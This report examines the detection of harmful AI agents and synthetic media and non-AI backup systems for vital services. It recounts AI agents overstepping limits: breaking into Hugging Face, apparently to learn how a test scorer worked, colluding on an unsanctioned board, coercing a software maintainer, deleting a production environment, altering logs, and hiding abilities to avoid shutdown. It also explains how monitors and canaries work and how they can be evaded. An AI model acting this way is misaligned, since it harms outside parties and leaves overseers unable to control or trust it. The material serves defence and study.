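# Sharing AI detection tools and preparing backup systems that do not depend on AI

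## What the proposal covers and which failures it prepares for

Sharing AI detection tools and preparing backup systems that work without AI are two ways to prepare for incidents in which artificial intelligence does harm or becomes unavailable. Detection means recognising harmful AI activity early and sharing warnings among governments, companies and universities. Backup means keeping vital services such as payments, water and navigation running when their operators cannot use or trust AI, or the digital systems that AI can reach. Both practices have a long history outside AI. Banks and power companies already share warnings about intruders through information-sharing centres (ISACs), each serving one sector, and hospitals had backup generators long before they had computers. The proposal is to extend both practices to AI and plan them together.

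### Why a warning needs a fallback

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment account. A detection tool is software or a procedure that flags AI agents, AI-run break-ins or AI-generated media. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. When one organisation warns another, it mostly sends indicators, which are pieces of evidence, such as a network address, a file's fingerprint or a pattern of behaviour, that the recipient can search for in its own records.

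Backup planning starts with the minimum service level, the smallest output of a service that the public can manage with for a stated time. A fallback is the prepared alternative that delivers this output when the normal system is down or may be unreliable. It is part of a continuity plan, which also covers how to restore the rest of the service afterwards.

Suppose a water company learns overnight that an intruder has probably reached its pump controllers. If it has no other way to run the pumps, it can only leave them under suspect control or cut off the water, so its manager will most likely wait for stronger evidence. If the night crew can run the pumps by hand at reduced pressure, the manager can act on a probable warning, since a false alarm would mean only one awkward night. Backups also depend on detection, because an intrusion that goes unnoticed for weeks can spread to the backup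 copies, and the company would later restore the damage along with the data.

Leo Simonovich, head of industrial cyber security at Siemens Energy, said in the trade magazine POWER that AI can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while companies that run critical infrastructure take months to discover an incident and recover from it. He gives no source for either figure, and his employer supplies that industry. If he is even roughly right, better detection shortens only part of those months, and the public needs some service during the rest.

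### Four failures

People can use AI to carry out attacks. *JADEPUFFER*, a summary of one such case by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes a ransomware attack that an AI agent ran through several stages. The agent used a flaw publicly known since 2021 and an unchanged default signing key to get into a server that held other programs' settings. It encrypted all 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals and left a ransom note with a Bitcoin address. None of these techniques was new, but the researchers who studied the case singled out the agent's autonomy in carrying out and adapting steps that would once have needed a person to direct them.

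An AI agent can also overstep its limits without anyone intending an attack. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined the attack, apparently to understand how the test's scorer worked. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were the likely source. This is usually called loss of control, which means that an AI system acts outside its authorised limits and its operators cannot promptly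 stop it, in this case because they did not yet know that the agents were theirs.

Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) reports that a United Nations panel of 40 experts offered two possible explanations for the Hugging Face breach. The milder one is that OpenAI overlooked basic cyber security and its safeguards lagged behind what the agents could do. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. Detection tools that catch careless agents may therefore miss those that hide their actions.

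In a smaller case in June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Rediff's *Cyberattacks result in food spoilage across European supermarkets*, an article from the autumn, dates OpenAI's breach of an Australian health department website to the previous month, so the news may have come out well after the event. Whether this was strictly a loss of control depends on how quickly OpenAI's staff could have stopped the agent.

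AI services can become unavailable. If a bank's fraud checks run on a model hosted by another company, an outage at that company stops the checks. They also stop if the model is shut down because it has become dangerous, and in that case service is unlikely to be restored quickly. A shutdown may be the right response to a loss of control, but it can also disrupt the services that depend on the model. *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul about a Financial Times analysis, describes a mild case of a developer withholding a model. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because of the model's skill at finding security holes. The article also describes a less direct effect. AI now finds software flaws so fast that administrators must rush to install updates, and American officials have linked that rush to outages in Microsoft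 services, air traffic and an internal network of the National Security Agency.

Finally, systems can stay online even when their records and instructions cannot be trusted. *When Digital Trust Fails, Society Still Has To Function*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, describes a hypothetical hospital whose computers all run but whose staff cannot tell which medication orders are authentic. Something close to this has happened in operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, switches and signals. On 30 November 2026, security researchers at Unit 42 reported that CyberAv3ngers, a group with links to Iran, had tampered with the safety logic of controllers in attacks on American water and British energy infrastructure. YAC News' *Iran-linked hackers target U.S. water and UK energy infrastructure* (2026) reports that the tampering weakened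 alarms. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (2026) adds that the hackers had moved from one vendor's equipment to several. An operator at such a plant could see no alarms and wrongly conclude that everything was working safely.

### The French refrigeration attack

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, intruders remotely changed the defrost settings of refrigeration controllers at about 700 French retail sites. No role for AI in the attack has been confirmed. The government's account, CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), records heavy stock losses and at least 15 fires. The victims included large chains, small butchers and an abattoir. The attack also reached some small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their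 attack workflow* (2026) cites an estimate of food losses in the tens of millions of euros.

The Standard's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges* quotes the Paris prosecutor as saying that the attackers worked through the controllers' web interfaces and simultaneously disabled the alarms that should have gone off as temperatures rose. The freezers warmed up and no alarm sounded, so this is also a case of systems that stay online but give misleading signals.

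France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that uses the name CyberAv3ngers. CERT-FR based this on four findings: the attackers' servers had also scouted other industrial equipment in a way typical of the unit, the attackers used a scanning tool that the unit favours, a propaganda channel tied to the unit publicised the attack within a day or so, and the servers contained traces of Farsi. None of these findings concerns AI. The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026) notes that Iran denies any role. By late November, nobody had attributed similar attacks that month on supermarkets in ten other European countries. Sabin (2026), in *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*, wrote on 2 December that Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence firm that tracks the group, had still not determined whether AI played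 a part.

The attackers may not have needed AI. Vincent Strubel, who heads the French cyber security agency ANSSI, told the Senate that some of the equipment could be reached directly from the internet and had weak passwords and poorly secured administration pages. Laurence reports in *Cyberattaque des frigos* that ANSSI has advised against such exposure since 2014 but cannot force supermarkets to follow its advice. If no AI took part, a tool built to recognise AI activity would have detected nothing that night. A second thermometer with its own alarm would have worked whether a person or an AI had changed the settings.

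### Three grades of independence

How independent must a backup, such as that second thermometer, be from the system it replaces? The scale below is a working convention, not taken from any official standard, and its examples are for a shop's cold store.

| Grade | What the fallback does without | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any AI model in the loop | An ordinary digital controller with fixed settings |
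| 2 | Any network, supplier or login shared with the exposed system | A separate alarm from another maker, with its own sensor and its own line |
| 3 | Any networked software at all | A mechanical thermostat, and an employee who reads a thermometer |

Grade 1 corresponds to the term "non-AI-dependent" and means that the fallback can deliver the minimum service level, and engineers can restore it, without any AI model running. A payment system that runs on conventional code fails the test if its engineers can no longer rebuild it without an AI coding assistant. Grade 1 is enough for an outage or shutdown of AI services, but it offers very little protection against an intruder. According to Rediff, Danfoss, one of the makers of the French controllers, said that most of the affected systems were older products that no longer received updates. Those older products would very probably have passed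 grade 1.

Grade 2 guards against common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both a system and its backup because they share a component, supplier or credential. Eurasia Review lists some arrangements that only look redundant: a backup server that reproduces the same corrupted record, a second communications link that checks users through the same compromised login service, and a second control room that runs software from the same supplier. Isolation, which means cutting a vital system off from all other networks while keeping it running, removes the shared network but not the other shared dependencies, so the isolated system still contains any fault that came with the supplier's last update.

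Grade 3 leaves no networked software to attack, but it is slower, can handle less work, and is subject to human mistakes. Paper records can also be wrong, for example when a nurse prints a ward list from a corrupted database. A manual fallback against untrustworthy records therefore also needs records that somebody kept separately before the trouble began.

### How large the threat is, and how near

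In the days after the French attack, Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI research company Elicit, said it was plausible that AI-powered attacks could hit the power grid, financial systems, internet infrastructure or water supplies within a year. He advised households to prepare for two weeks of disruption with cash, backup power, satellite internet and at least 14 gallons of water per person. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* pointed out that he had presented no evidence for the one-year timeline, and that taking over one type of exposed controller falls far short of taking over a power grid. His claim is also weak because "plausible" gives no probability, and a year without such attacks would not refute it.

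Robert Lee, head of the industrial security firm Dragos, and Charl van der Walt, who leads security research at Orange Cyberdefense, focus on human attackers. Van der Walt's team counted about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and roughly 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. Adevărul reports that not all of the 2026 cases involved AI, and that none of the incidents his team analysed was a fully automated attack directed by AI. His figures fit his view that AI exposes security problems rather than creating them. The 2026 pace would give about 10,000 cases for the year, some 40 per cent more than in 2025, but the count had already been growing by about 36 per cent a year since 2020. The totals alone show little sign that the trend changed when capable agents arrived.

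This evidence is limited for two reasons. First, "fully automated" is a high bar, and the JADEPUFFER agent came close to meeting it, so the absence of fully automated attacks from one team's sample settles little. Second, extortion counts are poor evidence about sabotage, where the attacker wants damage and not money. Lee expects attacks on OT to kill people. He worries that groups such as the hackers who struck Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 could feed what they learned there into a model and attack on a larger scale.

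Much of the disagreement is about whether AI can give attackers knowledge of the machinery. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) draws on a review of roughly forty industrial incidents from the second quarter of 2026. Most were routine phishing, backdoors and ransomware. In the handful that reached machinery, the deciding factor was how well the attacker understood the plant. One intruder at an Israeli food producer held the right valves open, flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroyed them.

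If such understanding is the bottleneck, a result from the security company Claroty is worrying. Its field technology chief told Sabin that Claroty used about $6 worth of AI to recreate, in 28 minutes, six months of manual research on Danfoss refrigeration equipment. But Claroty sells protection for such equipment, and it already had the answer, which made the work easier than the original research. The same executive thinks geopolitics is driving more of the rise in industrial hacking than AI is.

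Attackers are acquiring AI tools. Recorded Future found signs that the Iranian group had installed a gateway to several AI models. IntelFusions reports that Recorded Future also counted 2,978 servers running ARTEX, an open-source agent that carries out break-ins largely on its own, twice as many as a month earlier. The count does not show how, or whether, the servers' owners have used them in attacks.

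Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, fears a worst case that falls between the two camps. In it, an attack with some AI component accidentally escapes its makers' control and spreads like WannaCry or NotPetya, but faster. Those malicious programs crippled hospitals and companies across the world in 2017. In Martin's scenario, ambulances would turn back and shops could not take payments. He doubts that such an attack would be fully automated.

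Lee and van der Walt's account of what has happened so far fits the present evidence better, and Stuhlmüller's year is a guess. This matters more for deciding what to fund first than for designing a fallback. Taking controllers off the open internet and changing their passwords costs less than any backup system and, judging by Strubel's account, might have spared France most of the damage. But ANSSI had been giving that advice for twelve years when the freezers warmed up, so a plan for vital services has to allow for operators who have not followed it.

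## Recognising AI agents, AI-run intrusions and synthetic media

An operator who has left a controller exposed will usually learn of an intruder from records, such as a login at an odd hour, a changed setting or a connection to an unfamiliar address. Records are also the main way to recognise an AI agent, but agents make them harder to interpret. An agent often works through an account that somebody deliberately gave it, so its login looks ordinary, and it may be able to alter the records of what it did. For faked recordings and images, the file itself may be the only evidence available.

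### What each layer records

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA), and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that arise while a company trains or tests highly capable AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because a recent executive order requires it.

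According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies want developers to monitor four layers: the model, the software that turns its output into actions, the host computer and the network. The table adds identity, which covers the accounts an agent uses and the tokens, or digital passes, that give it access to other services.

| Layer | What it records | What would look abnormal | What it misses |
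|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts, written-out reasoning, answers | Reasoning about how to get round a limit | Anything the model does not write out |
| Agent software | Tool calls, including refused ones, and use of memory | A tool that the task does not need | What the tool goes on to do elsewhere |
| Host | Programs started, files changed | A new program that restarts itself | Actions on other machines |
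| Network | Destinations, times and volumes of traffic | An address that is not on the approved list | Harmful requests to an approved address |
| Identity | Logins, tokens, changes of permission | A permission that nobody asked for | Misuse of a permission the agent really has |

An incident can look innocent in one log and suspicious in another. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide written with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and, through it, gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The identity records show a trusted agent using permissions it really has, so no alarm goes off. Evidence of the attack is more likely to appear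 in the agent software's log, as an unusual request from a tool that had no reason to make it.

This is why the five countries' agencies recommend monitoring everything an agent does. According to TechInformed, that includes user prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning, decisions, actions and any change of identity or privilege. The logs are hard for people to review because agents can work faster than people can read and, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre acknowledges, long chains of reasoning fill the logs with repetitive, loosely structured text. In practice, a program, often another AI model, will read the logs first and pass a small part of them to a person.

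The monitoring program can itself be attacked. The American agencies advise developers to treat any output that a monitor reads as if it might contain an attack on the monitor, and to have both people and AI systems try to defeat the monitors before relying on them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that AI systems should do such testing only where exceeding their limits could not harm critical systems.

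### What counts as abnormal

An operator can define abnormal behaviour by setting a boundary, which means listing in advance what an agent may access and flagging everything else. Another option is to record ordinary behaviour over some weeks as a baseline and flag departures from it.

Boundaries work well for limiting which addresses and files an AI agent can use, but badly for limiting what it uses them for. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not to place an order. If its account permits both, a list of approved addresses will not stop it from ordering, because it visits the same supplier's website for both tasks.

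Something similar happened in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, set advanced agents a hacking exercise. In 10 of 122 runs the agents took unauthorised actions against real projects and people, 19 actions in all. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The testers had given the agents internet access on purpose, so the connections themselves were within bounds. What the agents did with them was not. (The testers had also switched off some safeguards, so 10 in 122 is not a failure rate for agents on sale.)

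Baselines of normal behaviour are hard to set for AI agents because the same prompt can lead an agent to different actions on different days. Widening a baseline to reduce false alarms lets a patient intruder through. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also warns that a thief who holds an agent's credentials inherits its reputation, so a tool tuned to that agent's normal behaviour may not flag the thief's activity until it is plainly odd.

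Many organisations cannot build a baseline yet because they do not know which agents they have. Saul (2026), who runs the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with security incidents, advises them to list every role, key and service account that their AI systems use before an incident, and to record where a compromise could look like normal behaviour. The five countries' agencies recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent that is not on it. Checking agents against the registry needs no statistics, because an unregistered agent is abnormal whatever it is doing.

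Outside intruders are harder to recognise because they choose their own disguise. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026), the NSA reports that attackers use AI to automate every stage of a break-in, including the use of legitimate tools already on the victim's network. In August 2026 the NSA and other agencies warned that attackers had scouted a widely used family of Siemens industrial controllers with AI-written scripts disguised as monitoring tools. An alarm that exempts monitoring tools by name would not have detected these scripts.

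In the first hours of an intrusion, it hardly matters whether a person or an AI is behind it, because the stolen account needs blocking either way. The distinction matters later, because a developer can shut down its own runaway agent at the source, while a criminal's agent may also be attacking many other targets in the same way.

The staff who read the alerts matter as much as the tools. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two exercises in which CISA testers attacked critical infrastructure organisations at their request. At one organisation, the testers broke into several workstations, extended their privileges across the network and moved on to further systems without the security team flagging them. At the other, the security team caught and isolated the first intrusion, so the testers had to continue as if they had kept a foothold,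 and the team intercepted part of that activity too. The testers were human and two organisations are too few to generalise from, but an organisation that misses human intruders working at ordinary speed is unlikely to catch faster ones.

### Records that the agent cannot write

The most valuable of these records are those kept by the system the agent acts on, such as a bank's log of a payment request or a file server's log of a deletion. The agent's own log is weaker evidence.

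An agent with broad permissions can change its log. In another scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a malicious employee asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to. The agencies recommend keeping agents in separate enclaves from which they cannot write to any log.

An agent can also misdescribe its actions. The same guide mentions AI systems that have given false information or hidden their abilities, for instance to avoid being shut down. An agent's account can also be wrong without any deception. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that Anthropic's test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with a partner, although the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation.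 A log of those models' reasoning would describe attacks on imaginary companies, even though the real companies' logs would show a break-in.

The receiving system's records are also the ones a victim already has. When a vendor hosts an agent, the vendor holds the record of its reasoning, and the customer holds the records of logins, files and databases. A third party that the agent attacks has only its own records and may wait a long time for an explanation. Hugging Face waited about a week, and TechRadar lists longer delays. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies.

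Many organisations delete such logs after 90 days. Under that limit, the evidence of the Gemini break-ins would have been deleted before Google confirmed them, and Australian investigators would have had six days left before the logs were deleted. Keeping logs longer takes some extra storage, but it is worthwhile because they are the only record that the agent did not help write.

But the receiving system's log shows what happened and very little about why. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises the findings of a NIST workshop held in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Conventional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss a change in a model's behaviour, or a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Participants wanted "reasoning-layer telemetry", a running record of what goes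 on inside the agent. They also said that AI systems may behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators often cannot reproduce an incident and depend on records saved at the time.

It makes sense to keep both kinds of record and compare them. If the agent's log lists one file read but the file server's log shows four hundred copied, the mismatch is a better alarm than either log alone. The American agencies ask developers to preserve time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that include the actions the controls blocked. According to The Vanguard USA, they also want shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, so that a loss of monitoring is treated as an alarm.

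Poor records also harm the public. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that an organisation that cannot see how far an AI incident has spread may suspend whole systems when suspending part of them would be enough. For example, a water company with poor logs has to treat all its pumping stations as suspect, when good logs might have let it isolate just one.

### What the American guidance leaves out

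The October practices define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so the definition excludes cases in which an attacker tricks an agent with a prompt injection. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

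The definition suits a developer writing a report after the event. It is a poor criterion for an alarm, because whoever runs the receiving system sees the same deleted files in both cases.

In the TechRadar article, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga makes the broader complaint that the practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, and by his own tally the true number is probably above 80. About half of the cases reached an outside party that was not training or testing an agent at the time. He also objects that the list of layers to monitor leaves out identity, the layer where an agent inside a company exercises its powers.

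His company is in the security business, so he has an interest in finding gaps, but he is partly right on both points. Under the practices, developers should inform everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through, and share timelines and transcripts with them, but victims get no advice on how to notice the agent themselves. On identity, the practices call for minimal access, and ExecutiveGov notes that the document refers to a separate report by CISA and NIST on protecting identity tokens. Developers should also revoke credentials that an agent has used, but TechRadar points out that this covers only credentials under the developer's own control, so victims have to revoke the rest themselves. The practices therefore cover identity in prevention and response but omit it from the list of things to watch, even though identity records are among the few things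 a company that rents its agents can watch.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST will revise its main guide to incident response and may update its guide to managing logs. The revised incident-response guide may have one part on attacks against AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction. NIST (2026) had already recorded repeated calls for more guidance in a March report on monitoring AI systems after release, which drew on three workshops and a literature review.

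The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, is working on standards for AI agent identity. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the ITU's security standards group has grown from eight projects on AI agents to 25 within a year, and the work also covers behaviour monitoring and auditable records. A standard can specify what evidence an agent must leave behind, but only governments can make anyone adopt it.

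### Decoys

Decoys avoid much of the trouble with boundaries and baselines. The American agencies recommend placing "canaries" in an agent's environment to reveal when it has gone out of bounds. A canary can be a file with a tempting name, a password that opens nothing of value, or a dummy server. No legitimate task requires touching it, so the operator can set an alarm on it and treat any access, by a person or a program, as suspicious.

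The operator doesn't need to know how a hostile AI agent behaves, and the alarm works equally well against a human intruder. This is useful when nobody can yet tell whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent, as in the French refrigeration attack. A dummy controller on the open internet would attract automated scans all day, so its alarms would mean very little. Inside a company's network, the same dummy ought to raise no alarms for months. Even there, backup programs and the company's own security scanners touch everything they can reach, so staff must exempt them by identity and check that nobody else is using that identity.

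A canary cannot detect an agent that does harm entirely within its permitted area. The purchasing agent that places a forbidden order, for example, never touches one. Decoys can therefore supplement the records above but cannot replace them.

A developer that has had an incident can test its detectors more directly. The American agencies suggest replaying the agent's recorded actions to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught them. They also warn that if the incident happened during training, the recovery should not make future misbehaviour harder to detect. A model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it might learn either to stop misbehaving or to avoid being caught.

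### Watching from outside

All of this requires access to someone's logs, but researchers without it can still look for traces in public. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) examined how far open-source intelligence, the systematic use of publicly available information, could reveal a loss of control over AI. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI safety, and listed 12 observable traces, rating each on how feasible it is to collect and how much it would reveal.

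Only two traces rate high on both counts. The first is transcripts, published by users, of AI systems behaving in a manipulative or disobedient way. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has documented hundreds of incidents from such material. The second is output that does not fit the task, because the system did far more than anyone asked or applied great sophistication to a trivial goal. Bollinger and colleagues mention an agent at Amazon Web Services that was supposed to fix a routine bug in December 2025 but deleted and rebuilt the whole production environment, and the service was down for 13 hours.

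Inhuman speed and stamina, which a layman might look for first, rate low, because they are easy to mimic.

The interviewees had most confidence in unexpected traffic to the computers that run leading AI models, though this trace is harder to collect. An agent built on a leading model must send each step of its reasoning to those computers, most of which belong to a small number of cloud companies, so the traffic could reveal an agent that nobody has authorised. Bollinger and colleagues call this the most reliable structural detection point available, and write that monitors can use it without privileged access. That claim fits poorly with their own ratings, which give this trace only medium feasibility and rate the detection of unexpected connections or self-copying as low unless a regulator grants access. They also acknowledge elsewhere that it is the cloud companies who can see the traffic.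 Without those companies' cooperation, an outside observer has only the transcripts, public code repositories and procurement records.

The method also misses agents that run on their owners' own machines, and it works slowly. Bollinger and colleagues accept that it cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence on its own. When they published in June 2026, they wrote that there was not yet a confirmed real case on which to validate their framework. The Hugging Face attack came within three weeks of publication. Published transcripts are unlikely to have revealed it, because the agents were in a company's internal test and had no outside users to publish transcripts.

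Their most practical finding may be that as an agent proves useful, its operators read its work less critically and lose track of what it has done, until it is making decisions that nobody meant to hand over. To detect this, an organisation has to track how many of the agent's proposals its staff approve and how long they spend on each.

### Faked voices, images and text

Synthetic media matter to vital services because these services receive instructions through media such as phone calls and video. A control room may get a call that imitates the voice of the grid operator's duty manager, or a bank may receive a fake video of its chief executive announcing that the bank is insolvent. Three technical methods can check such material, and each tests for something slightly different.

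A trained classifier estimates whether an item, such as an image or a voice recording, looks synthetic. Its developers train a model on many genuine and fake examples to tell them apart by small regularities, such as the texture of skin in an image or the spacing of frequencies in a voice. The classifier gives each new item a score, and the user picks a threshold above which an item counts as fake. This method needs no cooperation from whoever made the item. However, the classifier learns patterns particular to the generators in its training data, so it may miss fakes from new generators that produce different patterns.

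*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested leading open-source detectors on fakes and genuine items that had circulated in 2024. The items were collected from social media and from users of a deepfake-detection website. They comprised 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Detectors were scored by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Compared with older benchmarks, the AUC fell by 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images. A detector that started with an AUC near 1 would be not much better than random guessing after a fall of that size.

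Commercial detectors and open-source ones that the researchers retrained on part of the new material did better, but neither matched the accuracy of human forensic analysts. The collection probably makes detection look somewhat harder than it is, since people send a detection website the clips they already find hard to judge. But its fakes date from 2024, and generators have improved a great deal since.

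A statistical watermark is used to test only whether a particular company's model produced a piece of content. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known method for text. A language model writes one word at a time (strictly, one fragment of a word) and scores every word in its vocabulary at each step. Before the model chooses, a program uses a secret key and the preceding word to sort the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then adds a small bonus to the scores of the green words. The lists change at every step, and a reader notices nothing, but over a long passage green words appear more often than chance would explain.

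Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count. Let γ be the green share of the vocabulary, T the number of words in the passage and g the number of green words found. Unmarked text will contain about γT green words, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The test score is the distance from that expectation, measured in standard deviations:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

If a green list holds half the vocabulary, 200 words of unmarked text would have about 100 green words, give or take 7. If the tester counts 140, z is about 5.7, and fewer than one in a hundred million unmarked passages would score that high. In a 20-word message with the same proportion, 14 green words, z is only 1.8, which unmarked text reaches roughly one time in twenty. The method is therefore of little use for short messages. It also works poorly on passages that leave the model no choice of words, such as a telephone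 number or a quotation.

Unlike a classifier, a watermark has a false positive rate that the tester can calculate in advance. But only cooperating companies' models add watermarks, so a text without one may come from a person or from another company's model.

Signed provenance records certify where an item came from. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. A camera or editing program that supports it computes a fingerprint of the file, records which device or program made the file and how it was later edited, and signs all of this with a secret key. The viewer's software recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature. If anyone has altered the file since it was last signed, the new fingerprint won't match the signed one.

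A valid signature shows who signed the file and that it has not changed since, but not that the scene was real. A certified camera will sign a photograph of a staged event like any other. A missing signature shows almost nothing, because most devices do not add one and many websites discard the record when they compress an upload.

These methods do little to help the control room with its telephone call. The call is short and has no signed record, and the caller may have used a generator that adds no watermark. A classifier can score the call, but it is uncertain how useful the score would be. Staff can check whether the caller was the duty manager in a minute, without an AI model, by ringing the manager back on a number already on file.

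People can try to evade any tool in this section, from log monitors to classifiers, if they know it is in use. A detection rate measured without such attempts is therefore best read as an upper limit.

### How many alerts are true

Even a detector that performs as advertised can be nearly useless if the thing it looks for is rare. Let r be the share of cases that are harmful, s the detection rate (the share of harmful cases that the tool flags) and f the false positive rate. Harmful cases that raise an alert make up s·r of the total. Harmless ones that raise an alert make up f·(1−r). The share of alerts that are true is therefore

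s·r / (s·r + f·(1−r))

Suppose a company monitors a million agent sessions, of which 10 are harmful, with a tool that catches 95 per cent of harmful sessions and wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand. The tool will raise about 9.5 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so about 0.9 per cent of its alerts will be true. An analyst who spends ten minutes on each alert will need about four working weeks to check them all, and will learn long before finishing that most are false.

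Raising the detection rate hardly helps, because even perfect detection would add only half a true alert. For half of the alerts to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 harmless sessions.

Another remedy is to raise the alarm only when two different detectors agree. If their mistakes are independent, both will flag a harmless session once in a million times, and both will catch a harmful one about 90 per cent of the time. That gives nine true alerts and one false one. But detectors tend to make the same mistakes, particularly if they are trained on similar data. The table shows what happens when the second detector repeats some of the first one's false alarms, with the joint detection rate held at 90 per cent.

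| Detectors, on a million sessions with 10 harmful | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Two, with independent errors | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Two, and the second repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Two, and the second repeats half of them | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |

An overlap of a tenth is enough to remove most of the gain. This is a good reason to follow the October practices' recommendation that, when AI models help to check the facts of an incident, some should come from outside the family of the model under investigation. A network log and a model that reads the agent's reasoning should work better together than two models reading the same reasoning, because they are less likely to fail for the same reason.

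The formula also shows why laboratory results can mislead. In the British exercise, 10 of 122 runs, about 8 per cent, involved unauthorised actions. At that rate, almost 99 per cent of the example tool's alerts would be correct. With the same error rates, under 1 per cent would be correct at the company with ten harmful sessions in a million, even though the tool's makers had reported its laboratory performance accurately. A buyer needs to ask for the false positive rate on ordinary traffic and multiply it by the amount of traffic.

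Decoys can produce few false alarms even when harmful sessions are rare. Suppose there are ten harmful sessions and a million harmless ones, and an internal canary catches half of the harmful sessions but is touched by only one in a million harmless ones. It would produce five true alerts and one false one. Missing the other five harmful sessions is a serious gap, but staff will still be taking the canary's alarms seriously after a year.

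The reliability of a synthetic media detector's alerts depends largely on how many of the items it checks are fake. For example, a classifier might catch 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flag 10 per cent of genuine items. If a social network uses it to scan every upload, and one in a thousand is fake, fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts will be correct. If a newsroom uses it only on clips that its journalists already doubt, and half of those are fake, 90 per cent of the alerts will be correct.

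## Passing warnings and detection tools between organisations

When an analyst finds a real alert among hundreds of false ones, it can also help other organisations that face the same intruder, including some that will not have noticed anything. An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) tries to pass the warning from the first victim to its other members while it is still useful.

### The path of one warning

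Suppose a regional electricity company keeps a dummy controller on its internal network as a canary. One night, someone logs in to it with a maintenance contractor's account, and a script starts reading the settings of every controller it can find, pausing exactly two seconds between them. Staff block the account and copy the logs to a machine the intruder cannot reach. They take three indicators from the copies: the network address the login came from, the script's fingerprint and the two-second pause.

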